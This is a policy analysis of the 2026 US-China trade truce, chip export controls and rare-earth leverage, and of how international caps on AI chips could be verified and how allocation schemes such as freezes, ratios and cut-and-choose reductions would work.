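The truce shows that both governments preferred a pause to a longer fight, but not which of them had more leverage. Suppose the cut-offs would have caused monthly losses of 10 units for the United States and 6 for China. Both would gain by stopping, and both would still gain if the losses were reversed. Only a much longer confrontation would have shown who could hold out, and neither government wanted one.

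The mineral suspension was also narrower than it sounded. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, points out that exporters still need ordinary licences and that China still bans sales to the American military or for military purposes (VOA, 2026).

### H200s with few buyers

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Neither side announced a Chinese concession in return. Beijing delayed the purchases and then capped them. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for unsold H200s in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times.

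Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

The low sales are weak evidence of how much Chinese companies want the H200. A company that wanted 100,000 but had permission to buy only 10,000 would look like a small customer. Some companies may also have needed fewer H200s because they could rent better Nvidia chips abroad. If so, demand for H200s should rise now that Washington has restricted those rentals, although the caps could keep sales from rising with it.

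### September 2026: controls "off the table"

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, as Xi arrived for a state visit to Washington, Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027. He said the two sides had discussed whether they could make a bigger deal instead of several small ones, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was behind on its purchases of other farm products. The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

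The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the United States had taken every export control that was a national security issue "off the table". Neither government's summary of the summit mentioned chip controls. This was a change from May 2024, when Chinese officials had said that progress on AI safety depended on the United States unwinding those controls, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times.

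China's silence fits Kyle Chan's view that Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. The consultant Paul Triolo says neither government can admit progress on these issues, because critics at home would see it as a concession. He also warns that China would treat any new control as a violation of the Busan deal and retaliate strongly.

### November 2026: chips rented abroad

Less than two months later, on 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a major new control on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

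Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance), according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Roughly 760 H200s would reach that threshold, and they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five or six weeks at 40 percent of their peak speed. The rule counts chips at linked sites together, so a cloud company can't avoid it by dividing them among several sites. Most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, whoever the customer is.

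American officials apparently thought rented chips had become a large gap in their controls. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Officials will consider licences case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could use the rule to block most rentals or very few.

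China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the United States broke a promise. The terms the White House published after Busan suspended the ownership rule but did not rule out new chip controls. Beijing may be relying on something the presidents said in private, or on its own view of what a truce requires. If Greer was right that chip controls were never part of the September talks, Washington can say it made no promise about them. China can reply that it would not have suspended its mineral controls if it had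 expected new American ones.

Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting its 2024 mineral ban return when the suspension was due to end on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient because different American agencies had "different practices". But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. Bessent, who leads the trade talks, runs the Treasury, so at least one of the agencies behind the rule almost certainly knew about the truce.

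The extension suggests Beijing thought a renewed trade war would hurt it more than the rule would, at least at first. Xi also has reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", and that bringing back the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. China may also be waiting. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said it was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

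### The position in early December

| Measure | Began | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Tariff relief under the Busan truce | November 2025 | Runs until 10 January 2027 |
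| US rule on foreign data centres | November 2026 | In force |
| Chinese controls on certain legged robots | November 2026 | Start on 29 December |

The American rule gives some data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days, until about 17 February, to obtain a licence. Both Chinese suspensions end before then. Zhou said China's response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies, but Beijing will have to decide whether to renew the suspensions before it can see the full effect.

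Relations have become more tense since the Shenzhen meeting. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. China had already accepted that level, but Washington warned that it could double the rate if the talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. On 30 November Beijing announced export controls on advanced legged robots, and hours later three American departments and agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China.

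Chinese firms made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). But many buyers are universities and other robot makers doing research, and factories don't yet use the robots on a large scale, so withholding them would do much less immediate harm than withholding magnets. It could also hurt Chinese suppliers. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree earns more than 40 percent of its revenue abroad.

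Trump expects to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce runs out.

### How using leverage wears it down

A country that loses a supply, or expects to, looks for another. Foreign suppliers' falling share of China's AI server market shows this with chips, although Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls. The United States has done the same with minerals. In July 2025, three months after the magnet controls began, the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

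The United States has been slow to replace Chinese minerals. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting exemptions for them from 1 January 2027, except in rare cases. Defence contractors warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines using only American and friendly suppliers, and the Pentagon has told them it will still allow exceptions. Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that permanent magnets and tungsten have been especially difficult. Two years after China's first ban, it still has considerable power to withhold minerals.

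Restoring supply can rebuild some of the lost leverage. When cheap Chinese magnets return to the market, a new American factory may be unable to compete, and its investors will be less willing to fund another. A guaranteed price protects the factory from this. The November business warning accused Beijing of trying to stop companies from diversifying their suppliers, which would help preserve its leverage.

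Shrinking dependence is also a reason to prefer short truces. Suppose reliable access to Chinese minerals is worth 12 to the United States this year, and it loses 9 a year from the chip concession it makes in return. A one-year deal leaves it 3 better off. But if new mines and factories reduce the value of that access by 30 percent a year, it will be worth 8.4 next year and 5.9 the year after. Over three years the United States would gain 26.3 and lose 27, so it should refuse a three-year deal on the same terms. China can make a similar calculation about American chips. If the two governments disagree about whose dependence is falling faster, a short truce lets them bargain again later.

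Short truces are risky because each renewal can fail. If each renewal had a 10 percent chance of failing, a truce that needed six renewals a year would have a 47 percent chance of collapsing within the year. Companies deciding whether to build a factory also can't rely on a supply that may stop in two months, so they keep looking for substitutes during the truce.

The erosion of leverage helps explain why neither side has offered permanent terms, but it can't explain why they chose two months instead of six for the latest extensions. Summits affected the length by giving both governments convenient dates, and Glaser thinks Beijing extended the mineral suspension by two months to roughly match the tariff deal.

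### Talking about AI without limiting it

None of these deals limits AI. Both countries could keep every promise in the truce while building data centres as fast as they liked.

The governments are discussing AI separately, in a dialogue on its risks and benefits. They agreed to that dialogue and the incident channel in September. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

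An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the dialogue and the channel have no provisions for enforcement or verification. It calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 was one, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Governments can probably agree on a hotline more easily than on a cap, because a hotline is useful to both sides regardless of which has more chips. But they can also easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement called for.

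After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human. If an officer ordered an attack and an AI system then picked every target, that would satisfy his second statement but probably not his first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

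### Should chip controls be part of a trade deal at all?

Greer held that national security controls should stay out of trade talks. If advanced chips would help the Chinese armed forces, selling China more soybeans doesn't make those chips less dangerous. Easing chip controls in exchange for magnets could teach Beijing that it can get chips by withholding minerals. The United States also can't take back chips it has sold.

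The argument for trading chip controls is that they may lose value. If China will soon make good substitutes, Washington should get something for the controls while Beijing still wants them removed. Refusing to discuss them could also make other agreements harder, as it did in 2024, when Chinese officials linked chip controls to AI safety. Chip companies add that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the best-known supporters of selling to China.

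Much of this dispute depends on how long the American lead will last. If Huawei's output remains a tiny fraction of Nvidia's through 2028, as Epoch AI expects, Washington loses little by waiting. If Chinese chips improve much faster, the controls will give it less leverage in each new round of talks. But someone who thinks even a few advanced chips would be dangerous in Chinese hands could oppose a trade in either case.

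Washington has kept its best chips out of the bargaining and has been flexible about weaker ones, but it has changed which chips it will allow China to buy. It barred the H20 in April 2025, yet by December it was willing to license the much more powerful H200. Controls may soon tighten. The Senate's annual defence bill includes a measure to bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to American ones. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats plan to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress takes office in January, the same month the truce expires.

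## Can a limit on chips be checked without exposing either side?

The talks between Washington and Beijing haven't yet given either government a way to check the other's AI programme. Under a cap on chips, each would want to inspect the other's data centres but would have reasons to keep inspectors out of its own. A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding chips, or it may be keeping to the limit but worrying about what else they would see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this worry is the main obstacle to limits on arms.

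### Why an honest government might refuse inspectors

The model has two states, one that might build up its arms in secret and one that fears it will. In each round, the fearful state can attack, build up its own forces, or offer a settlement. The other state then chooses whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to start arming anyway. Arming costs money and may take several rounds to succeed. Spies and satellites may detect it in the meantime, and inspectors make detection more likely. But inspectors can also learn things that would help their government in a war or an arms race, such as how well a base is defended.

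A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that detection must be likely enough that neither side would gain by cheating. The security requirement is that the inspecting side must not learn so much that it would do better to abandon the deal and use what it has learned.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the tests can conflict. Suppose state B would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. B no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent (30 divided by 50). State A's spies and satellites provide only a 20 percent chance, so B has to admit inspectors. A gets 50 from the deal and would get 42 from an arms race, but inspections also raise the value of a race to A. If that value rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points of detection the inspectors add, A has no reason to leave the deal even when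 detection is certain. If it rises by 4, A does as well by racing once detection reaches 40 percent. B can't safely allow more than 40 percent and A needs at least 60, so no level of inspection satisfies both.

In general, let *g* be B's gain from undetected cheating, *l* its loss if caught, and *p* the chance of detection without inspectors. Let *d* be what A gets from the deal, *w* what it would get from a race, and *s* the amount by which full transparency would raise *w*, per unit of added detection. A deal is possible only if

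*g*/(*g* + *l*) ≤ *p* + (*d* − *w*)/*s*.

Coe and Vaynman's own model also lets the two states bargain over how to share the benefits, but it has the same conflict between the two tests. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could allow enough inspection that A was sure to notice any cheating. If B then cheated, A would be no worse off than without a deal, because B would have armed anyway.

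The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when the limited item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to look in more places. It also gets worse when those places hold other secrets. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, whereas a ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases. Lower limits also need closer monitoring, because ten secretly built nuclear weapons change the balance much more under a ban than under a limit of a hundred.

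### Palaces, empty cupboards and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to inspect Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

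Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about the war is less convincing than the one about inspections, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely, and some American officials wanted Saddam gone for other reasons.

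Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspections because the ships were so large that spies and newspapers could follow their construction. The British Admiralty expected to miss small violations but catch large ones. Japan's heavy cruisers, about a third heavier than declared, suggest that this was too optimistic. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, since factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Doing so would have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. Inspections can therefore harm a country by exposing its weakness to an ally, even if its rival learns nothing new.

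The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in SALT I once satellites had improved. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers were harder to track. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles used more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

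A new Soviet leader had also taken office by then, so politics might explain why Moscow changed its position. The American change is better evidence for the theory, because Ronald Reagan was president for nearly all of both rounds of talks and his officials still chose less intrusive inspections. But these cases can't show how often the conflict prevents agreement, since a government that doesn't want a limit can always say inspections would endanger its secrets.

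### Are AI chips too useful to inspect?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies the same reasoning to technologies with both military and civilian uses. It considers two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on the technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn about many things outside the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies and found the pattern below.

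| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles | Intrusive inspections needed but tolerable, as with nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Limits possible with restricted inspections or each side's own intelligence, as with warships | Almost no agreements, as with drones and cyber weapons |

They call the last group the "dead zone", and AI chips seem to belong there. An owner can use the same chip to design medicines one day and plan air strikes the next without moving it, and companies, universities and armed forces all use the same models of chip. AI chips have one advantage over small drones, because owners usually keep them together in large, expensive buildings.

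But a cap on all AI chips wouldn't require anyone to separate military uses from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones but would have deprived civilians of cars and lorries. A cap on all AI chips would likewise leave inspectors with less to find out than a cap on military uses alone, but the economy would give up more.

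### Six checks and what they give away

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes checks on many kinds of claims, from the amount of computing power to the safety tests a developer has run. The table lists the main checks relevant to chips.

| Check | What it measures | What else it reveals | State in late 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | New chips and their buyers | Manufacturers' output and customers | Usable if companies open their books | Smuggling and older chips |
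| Registries | The declared owner and site of each chip | A map that could help an attacker | Simple to set up, but needs owners' cooperation | False or missing entries |
| On-site counts | Chips at a declared site | The site's layout, equipment and security | Usable now | Undeclared sites |
| Location checks | The rough position of a chip that responds | Where sensitive users keep their chips | Untested in a deal between rivals | Network delays and chips that don't respond |
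| Satellite and power data | Cooling equipment and steady electricity use | Little from satellites, more from power records | Satellites work for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
| Monitoring of use | Whether chips are training models | Possibly models, data and methods | Mostly unbuilt or untested | Prohibited work that looks permitted |

New chips are the easiest to count because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and one, TSMC, does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Chips already in use are harder to count, and Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but might leave about a million (5 percent of the total) unaccounted for.

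Company records are also a more reliable check on companies than on governments. A business that buys millions of dollars' worth of chips will normally report them to reduce its taxes, but a state that wants to hide chips can alter its own tax records. If China relied on smuggled chips, full and honest sales records could also reveal its suppliers, and Washington could then shut them down. Beijing might therefore refuse to provide such records even if it had no intention of exceeding the cap.

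Inspectors can check a random sample of the sites in a registry. Suppose a country declares 200 sites and has hidden extra chips at 10 of them. If inspectors choose 30 sites at random and can recognise undeclared chips, they have an 81 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The country exposes 15 percent of its sites, although it has to be willing to expose any of them. Random visits can't find a site missing from the registry.

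A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That may be enough to tell whether an exported chip is still in the right country, but a busy network can delay the answer and make the chip seem farther away. The test also depends on the chip holding a secret code that its owner can't copy to another machine.

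Each side can use satellites to look for hidden sites without the other's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because other buildings of that size rarely have such large cooling systems. Smaller data centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The estimate comes from one study, in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a government tries to conceal it.

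Power records have a similar weakness. A data centre uses electricity steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. A list of every large electricity user in a country would also reveal a lot to a rival about that country's industry and perhaps its military bases.

### Checking use without seeing the work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check what chips do while keeping models, data and code confidential. One approach uses security features inside the chip to record its activity, another uses a device that both governments have examined to intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses power meters to estimate how much computing a site has done. The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors repeat a sample of that work on a separate group of chips that both sides trust. If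 the declared work accounts for only 70 percent of the computing, the owner has to explain the rest.

The devices outside the chip could probably work with existing equipment, although the strongest versions would need new hardware. The approach inside the chip could reveal the most about what the chip is doing. However, owners might have to replace insecure chips, and a government would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that determined governments could evade these methods until engineers have built and tested them. Their working paper had not undergone formal peer review.

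A device like the missile sensor would show the other side only whether the owner had broken a rule. But if it records everything to determine this, somebody might steal the recordings. Both governments would have to inspect the device and its design, then stop anyone from altering it. A neutral agency could keep the recordings, but only if neither side could infiltrate it as the CIA had infiltrated the teams in Iraq.

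Older methods are more readily available. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, all of which have been used before. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could already work alongside employees, examine equipment and use AI to search company files for violations. Inspectors with that much access could probably spot a large secret training run, but they might also learn how a company trains its models. Because better methods make every chip more useful, that knowledge could be worth more to a rival than the violation the inspection prevented.

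Several weak checks can be fairly strong together. Suppose records and satellites each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and insiders have a 30 percent chance. If these chances are independent, all three checks miss the violation 17.5 percent of the time, so at least one exposes it more than four times out of five. The checks won't be fully independent, because a government that hides chips from satellites will probably also falsify records and choose its staff carefully.

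### What 100,000 missing chips could do

The accuracy the checks need depends on what undeclared chips could do. In a hypothetical example, a country declares a million H100-equivalents, but inspectors can establish the true number only to within 10 percent, so up to 100,000 could be undeclared. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, together they perform 4 × 10^19 per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

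With an error of 1 percent, up to 10,000 chips could be missing, and the same run would take about four years on them. Other countries would have much more time to find them. The table shows how this changes if methods improve threefold a year, the slowest of the three rates discussed earlier.

| Chips missing | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10% error) | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days |
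| 10,000 (1% error) | 1,447 days | 482 days | 161 days |

After two years, a 1 percent error leaves nearly as much danger as a 10 percent error does today, so making inspections ten times as accurate would gain only about two years. If methods improved sixteenfold a year, the gain would be about ten months.

Keeping the error to 1 percent would also be difficult. The 10,000 missing chips would fill a single site of about the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable, and an owner could divide them among smaller sites. If the country had 10 million chips, an error of 1 percent would again leave room for 100,000 hidden chips.

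A limit also becomes harder to enforce if the permitted stock of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding chips, with their computing power doubling every six months. The later the country that is behind secretly restarts development, the faster it can catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the beginning of the pause and less than 6 months after two years. Its rival then has less time to respond, so monitoring has to improve to deter cheating. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out a deal from the start.

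These dates depend on assumptions about how much each country values the pause, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If better monitoring exposed more secrets, as it does in Coe and Vaynman's model, the pause would probably end sooner.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train leading models to making inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. Owners would gradually retire their older chips, and the pause might last ten years.

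The proposal would make it much easier to distinguish permitted chips from prohibited ones. Inspectors now have to know what a chip is doing, because the same chip can both train models and answer questions. If the restriction worked, they could examine a chip's design and mostly ignore its daily use. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips would still have many uses but would be easier to distinguish, which would make them more like warships than cyber weapons. Inspectors could concentrate on the few factories able to make advanced chips and on the older chips still in service. The number of chips that could train new models would also stop growing, which would remove one cause of the shrinking response time in Gan's model.

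Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of 2026. He thinks a violation on that scale would be very hard to hide. That is true of a large data centre that inspectors already watch, but the earlier illustration suggests that 100,000 chips could be within the margin of error for an estimate of a large national stock. Fithian also says that tools to stop existing chips from training are still under development, so the first years of the pause would depend on methods that aren't ready.

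Three of the researchers acknowledge in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training methods improve. The census matters more than the later retirement of old chips, because an owner who hid chips from the census would not hand them over for retirement.

The most serious objection is that a ban on training doesn't stop AI from becoming more capable. Developers can also improve results during inference by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can use much more computation when it answers. For the 10,000 missing chips in the illustration, this would cut the training time from 289 days to about 3. The ban would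 also encourage manufacturers to produce large numbers of the chips best suited to inference.

Holliday says manufacturers could make inference-only chips that run only approved models. A secretly trained model would be much less useful because it would need other hardware. The most secure version would build the model permanently into the chip's circuits, so that nobody could load a different one. But approved models could still improve if their owners used more chips to run them, and a permanent model would be expensive to replace if somebody discovered a dangerous fault. Hardwiring models this way could therefore slow progress a great deal without firmly limiting what AI can do.

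Checking a limit on chips also depends on existing models being safe enough to run without close supervision. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small groups of chips. *AI Breakout Time* gives another reason to pause early. Existing models help researchers develop the next ones, so the more capable the permitted models are, the less time a cheater needs to produce a dangerous one.

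### Which limits could governments check?

Governments could already check a limit on new data centres above about 10 megawatts fairly well. Satellites would provide most of the evidence, and inspectors could visit a random sample of declared sites. Governments could also check a cap on new chips from the main manufacturers if those companies' governments opened the sales records. Neither check would require anyone to see a model or its training data. China's domestic chip factories would be harder to check, because their production figures would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

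Such checks might miss 5 or 10 percent of a country's chips. That would be acceptable in a deal meant to keep the two countries roughly equal, because a small hidden surplus wouldn't change the balance much, but not in a deal meant to prevent even one dangerous training run. Similarly, a few hidden nuclear weapons would matter less under a limit of a hundred than under a total ban.

A limit on the size of training runs that still allowed normal inference would need new hardware, or at least new devices attached to existing chips. So would a limit that relied on location checks or inference-only chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists proposals ranging from licences built into a chip's basic software to devices that monitor the connections between chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing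 to prepare verification measures. If the two governments started this work only after agreeing on a cap, they would have to rely on less accurate checks at first.

Some limits probably can't be checked with current methods without exposing too much. The main example is a ban on research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning all questions to AI models and their answers, and reviewing developers' training data. This could reveal customers' private information and the trade secrets that companies most want to protect, and it would miss research on hidden chips. Checking a cap on effective compute would also expose too much, because inspectors would need to know how efficiently each side trains its models. Military data centres would be even harder to check, since even a simple count might show an enemy which buildings to attack.

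## What terms can rivals accept while they disagree about leverage?

Even if inspectors can count each country's chips, the two governments still have to decide how many each should keep. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 2 million. The table applies four common kinds of limit to these stocks.

| Design | A's chips | B's chips | What they must agree on | Main objection |
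|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 million | 2 million | A date and what counts as a new chip | B stays behind for good |
| Equal ceiling of 4 million | 4 million | Up to 4 million | One number | A scraps 6 million while B may add 2 million |
| Fixed ratio of 5 to 2 | 10 million | Up to 4 million | How far ahead A should be | A loses part of its lead, and B is still second |
| Equal cuts of 20% | 8 million | 1.6 million | The starting figures | A gives up five times as many chips, and B is still second |

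A freeze requires the least agreement. The two sides don't have to decide who is stronger, as long as each can see whether the other is adding chips. B could even gain from a freeze if A was about to double its stock while B added only a million chips, since A's lead would otherwise grow from 5 to 1 to nearly 7 to 1. But if B expected to reach 10 million while A doubled to 20 million, a freeze would keep B from cutting A's lead to 2 to 1. President Reagan objected to a nuclear freeze because he thought the Soviet Union, once sure of its lead, would never agree to reductions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A fresh start*.

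With an equal ceiling, the parties can ignore their starting figures, but they have to agree on how high to set it. Under a ceiling of 12 million, A would not have to scrap anything but would soon have to stop growing, while B could keep building for years.

A fixed ratio is the hardest term to justify, because the two sides have to put a number on the leverage they disagree about. A could say that 5 to 1 reflects what it has built. B could reply that A's chips are also better and its engineers more experienced, so even 5 to 2 leaves A too far ahead. The naval powers agreed on a ratio in 1922, but their battleships were much easier to compare.

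Percentage cuts take more from the larger arsenal, and The Christian Science Monitor argues that they therefore move rivals towards parity. In the example, where A has 10 million chips and B has 2 million, a 20 percent cut reduces A's lead from 8 million chips to 6.4 million. But the ratio remains 5 to 1, however many times the two sides repeat the cut. Percentage cuts also reward a side for overstating its stock. If B declares 2.5 million chips, it can report a 20 percent cut to 2 million without destroying any.

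Deep cuts can create new dangers. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* warned in the 1980s that reducing the number of missile launchers could make a surprise attack easier to plan, because the attacker would have fewer targets to hit. With chips, deep cuts would make hidden stocks matter more. If B hides 100,000 chips, they add 5 percent to a declared stock of 2 million, but they would add 50 percent after the declared stock was cut by 90 percent.

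### One side sets the values and the other chooses

Chalmers (1991) pointed out in *Reciprocal Disarmament* that no treaty can quantify every important part of a country's military strength. In the 1980s Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, proposed a way for the superpowers to disarm without agreeing on what each weapon was worth. He borrowed the rule for sharing a cake between two children, in which one cuts and the other chooses.

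In the procedure described in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries* (Spencer, 1985), each side lists its own weapons and decides what percentage of its total military value each one represents. The two sides agree on a small cut, such as 1 percent, and each picks which of the other's weapons must be dismantled, up to that percentage. Both then revalue their remaining weapons and begin another round, but either side can stop if it suspects the other of cheating.

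Suppose A applies this to its chips, and the two sides agree on a cut of 10 points.

| A's chips | Value that A declares | Threat that B sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chips serving customers | 60 | 30 |
| Chips in large training clusters | 40 | 70 |

B takes all 10 points from the training clusters, which removes a quarter of them. A loses 10 percent of its chips' value by its own measure, while B sees the threat fall by a quarter of 70, or 17.5 percent. A then chooses from B's list in the same way. Each side can believe that it gave up 10 percent and removed more than 10 percent of the threat, because the two sides value the chips differently.

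If the owner gives a type of chip *v* points and the rival sees *t* points of threat in it, cutting one of the owner's points removes *t*/*v* points of threat. Each side's points add up to 100, so this ratio must be at least 1 for some type. A rival that chooses well can therefore always remove at least the agreed percentage of the threat it sees. An owner that assigns its points honestly loses exactly that percentage of its own value, whatever the rival picks.

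A dishonest owner can do better if it knows what its rival fears. If A declares 40 points for the customer chips and 60 for the training clusters, B still chooses the clusters, but 10 points now covers only a sixth of them. A really loses 6.7 percent, and B sees the threat fall by 11.7 percent. But if A exaggerates further and declares 20 and 80, B will take half of the undervalued customer chips, and A will really lose 30 percent.

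Items that work only together cause a bigger problem. If A lists its networking equipment separately and gives it 10 points, B could take all of it and leave A unable to train large models. A would have to list whole data centres instead. In Peter Lewis's extension of Salter's idea to many countries, each country would divide its forces into 10,000 packages. With a hundred countries, each would pick one package from every other country's list, so each would lose about 1 percent of its forces.

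Hidden stocks are the most serious problem, because a rival can't choose chips that aren't on the list. A could leave out the clusters that B fears most. An honest list also has a drawback, since it shows the rival what the owner most wants to protect.

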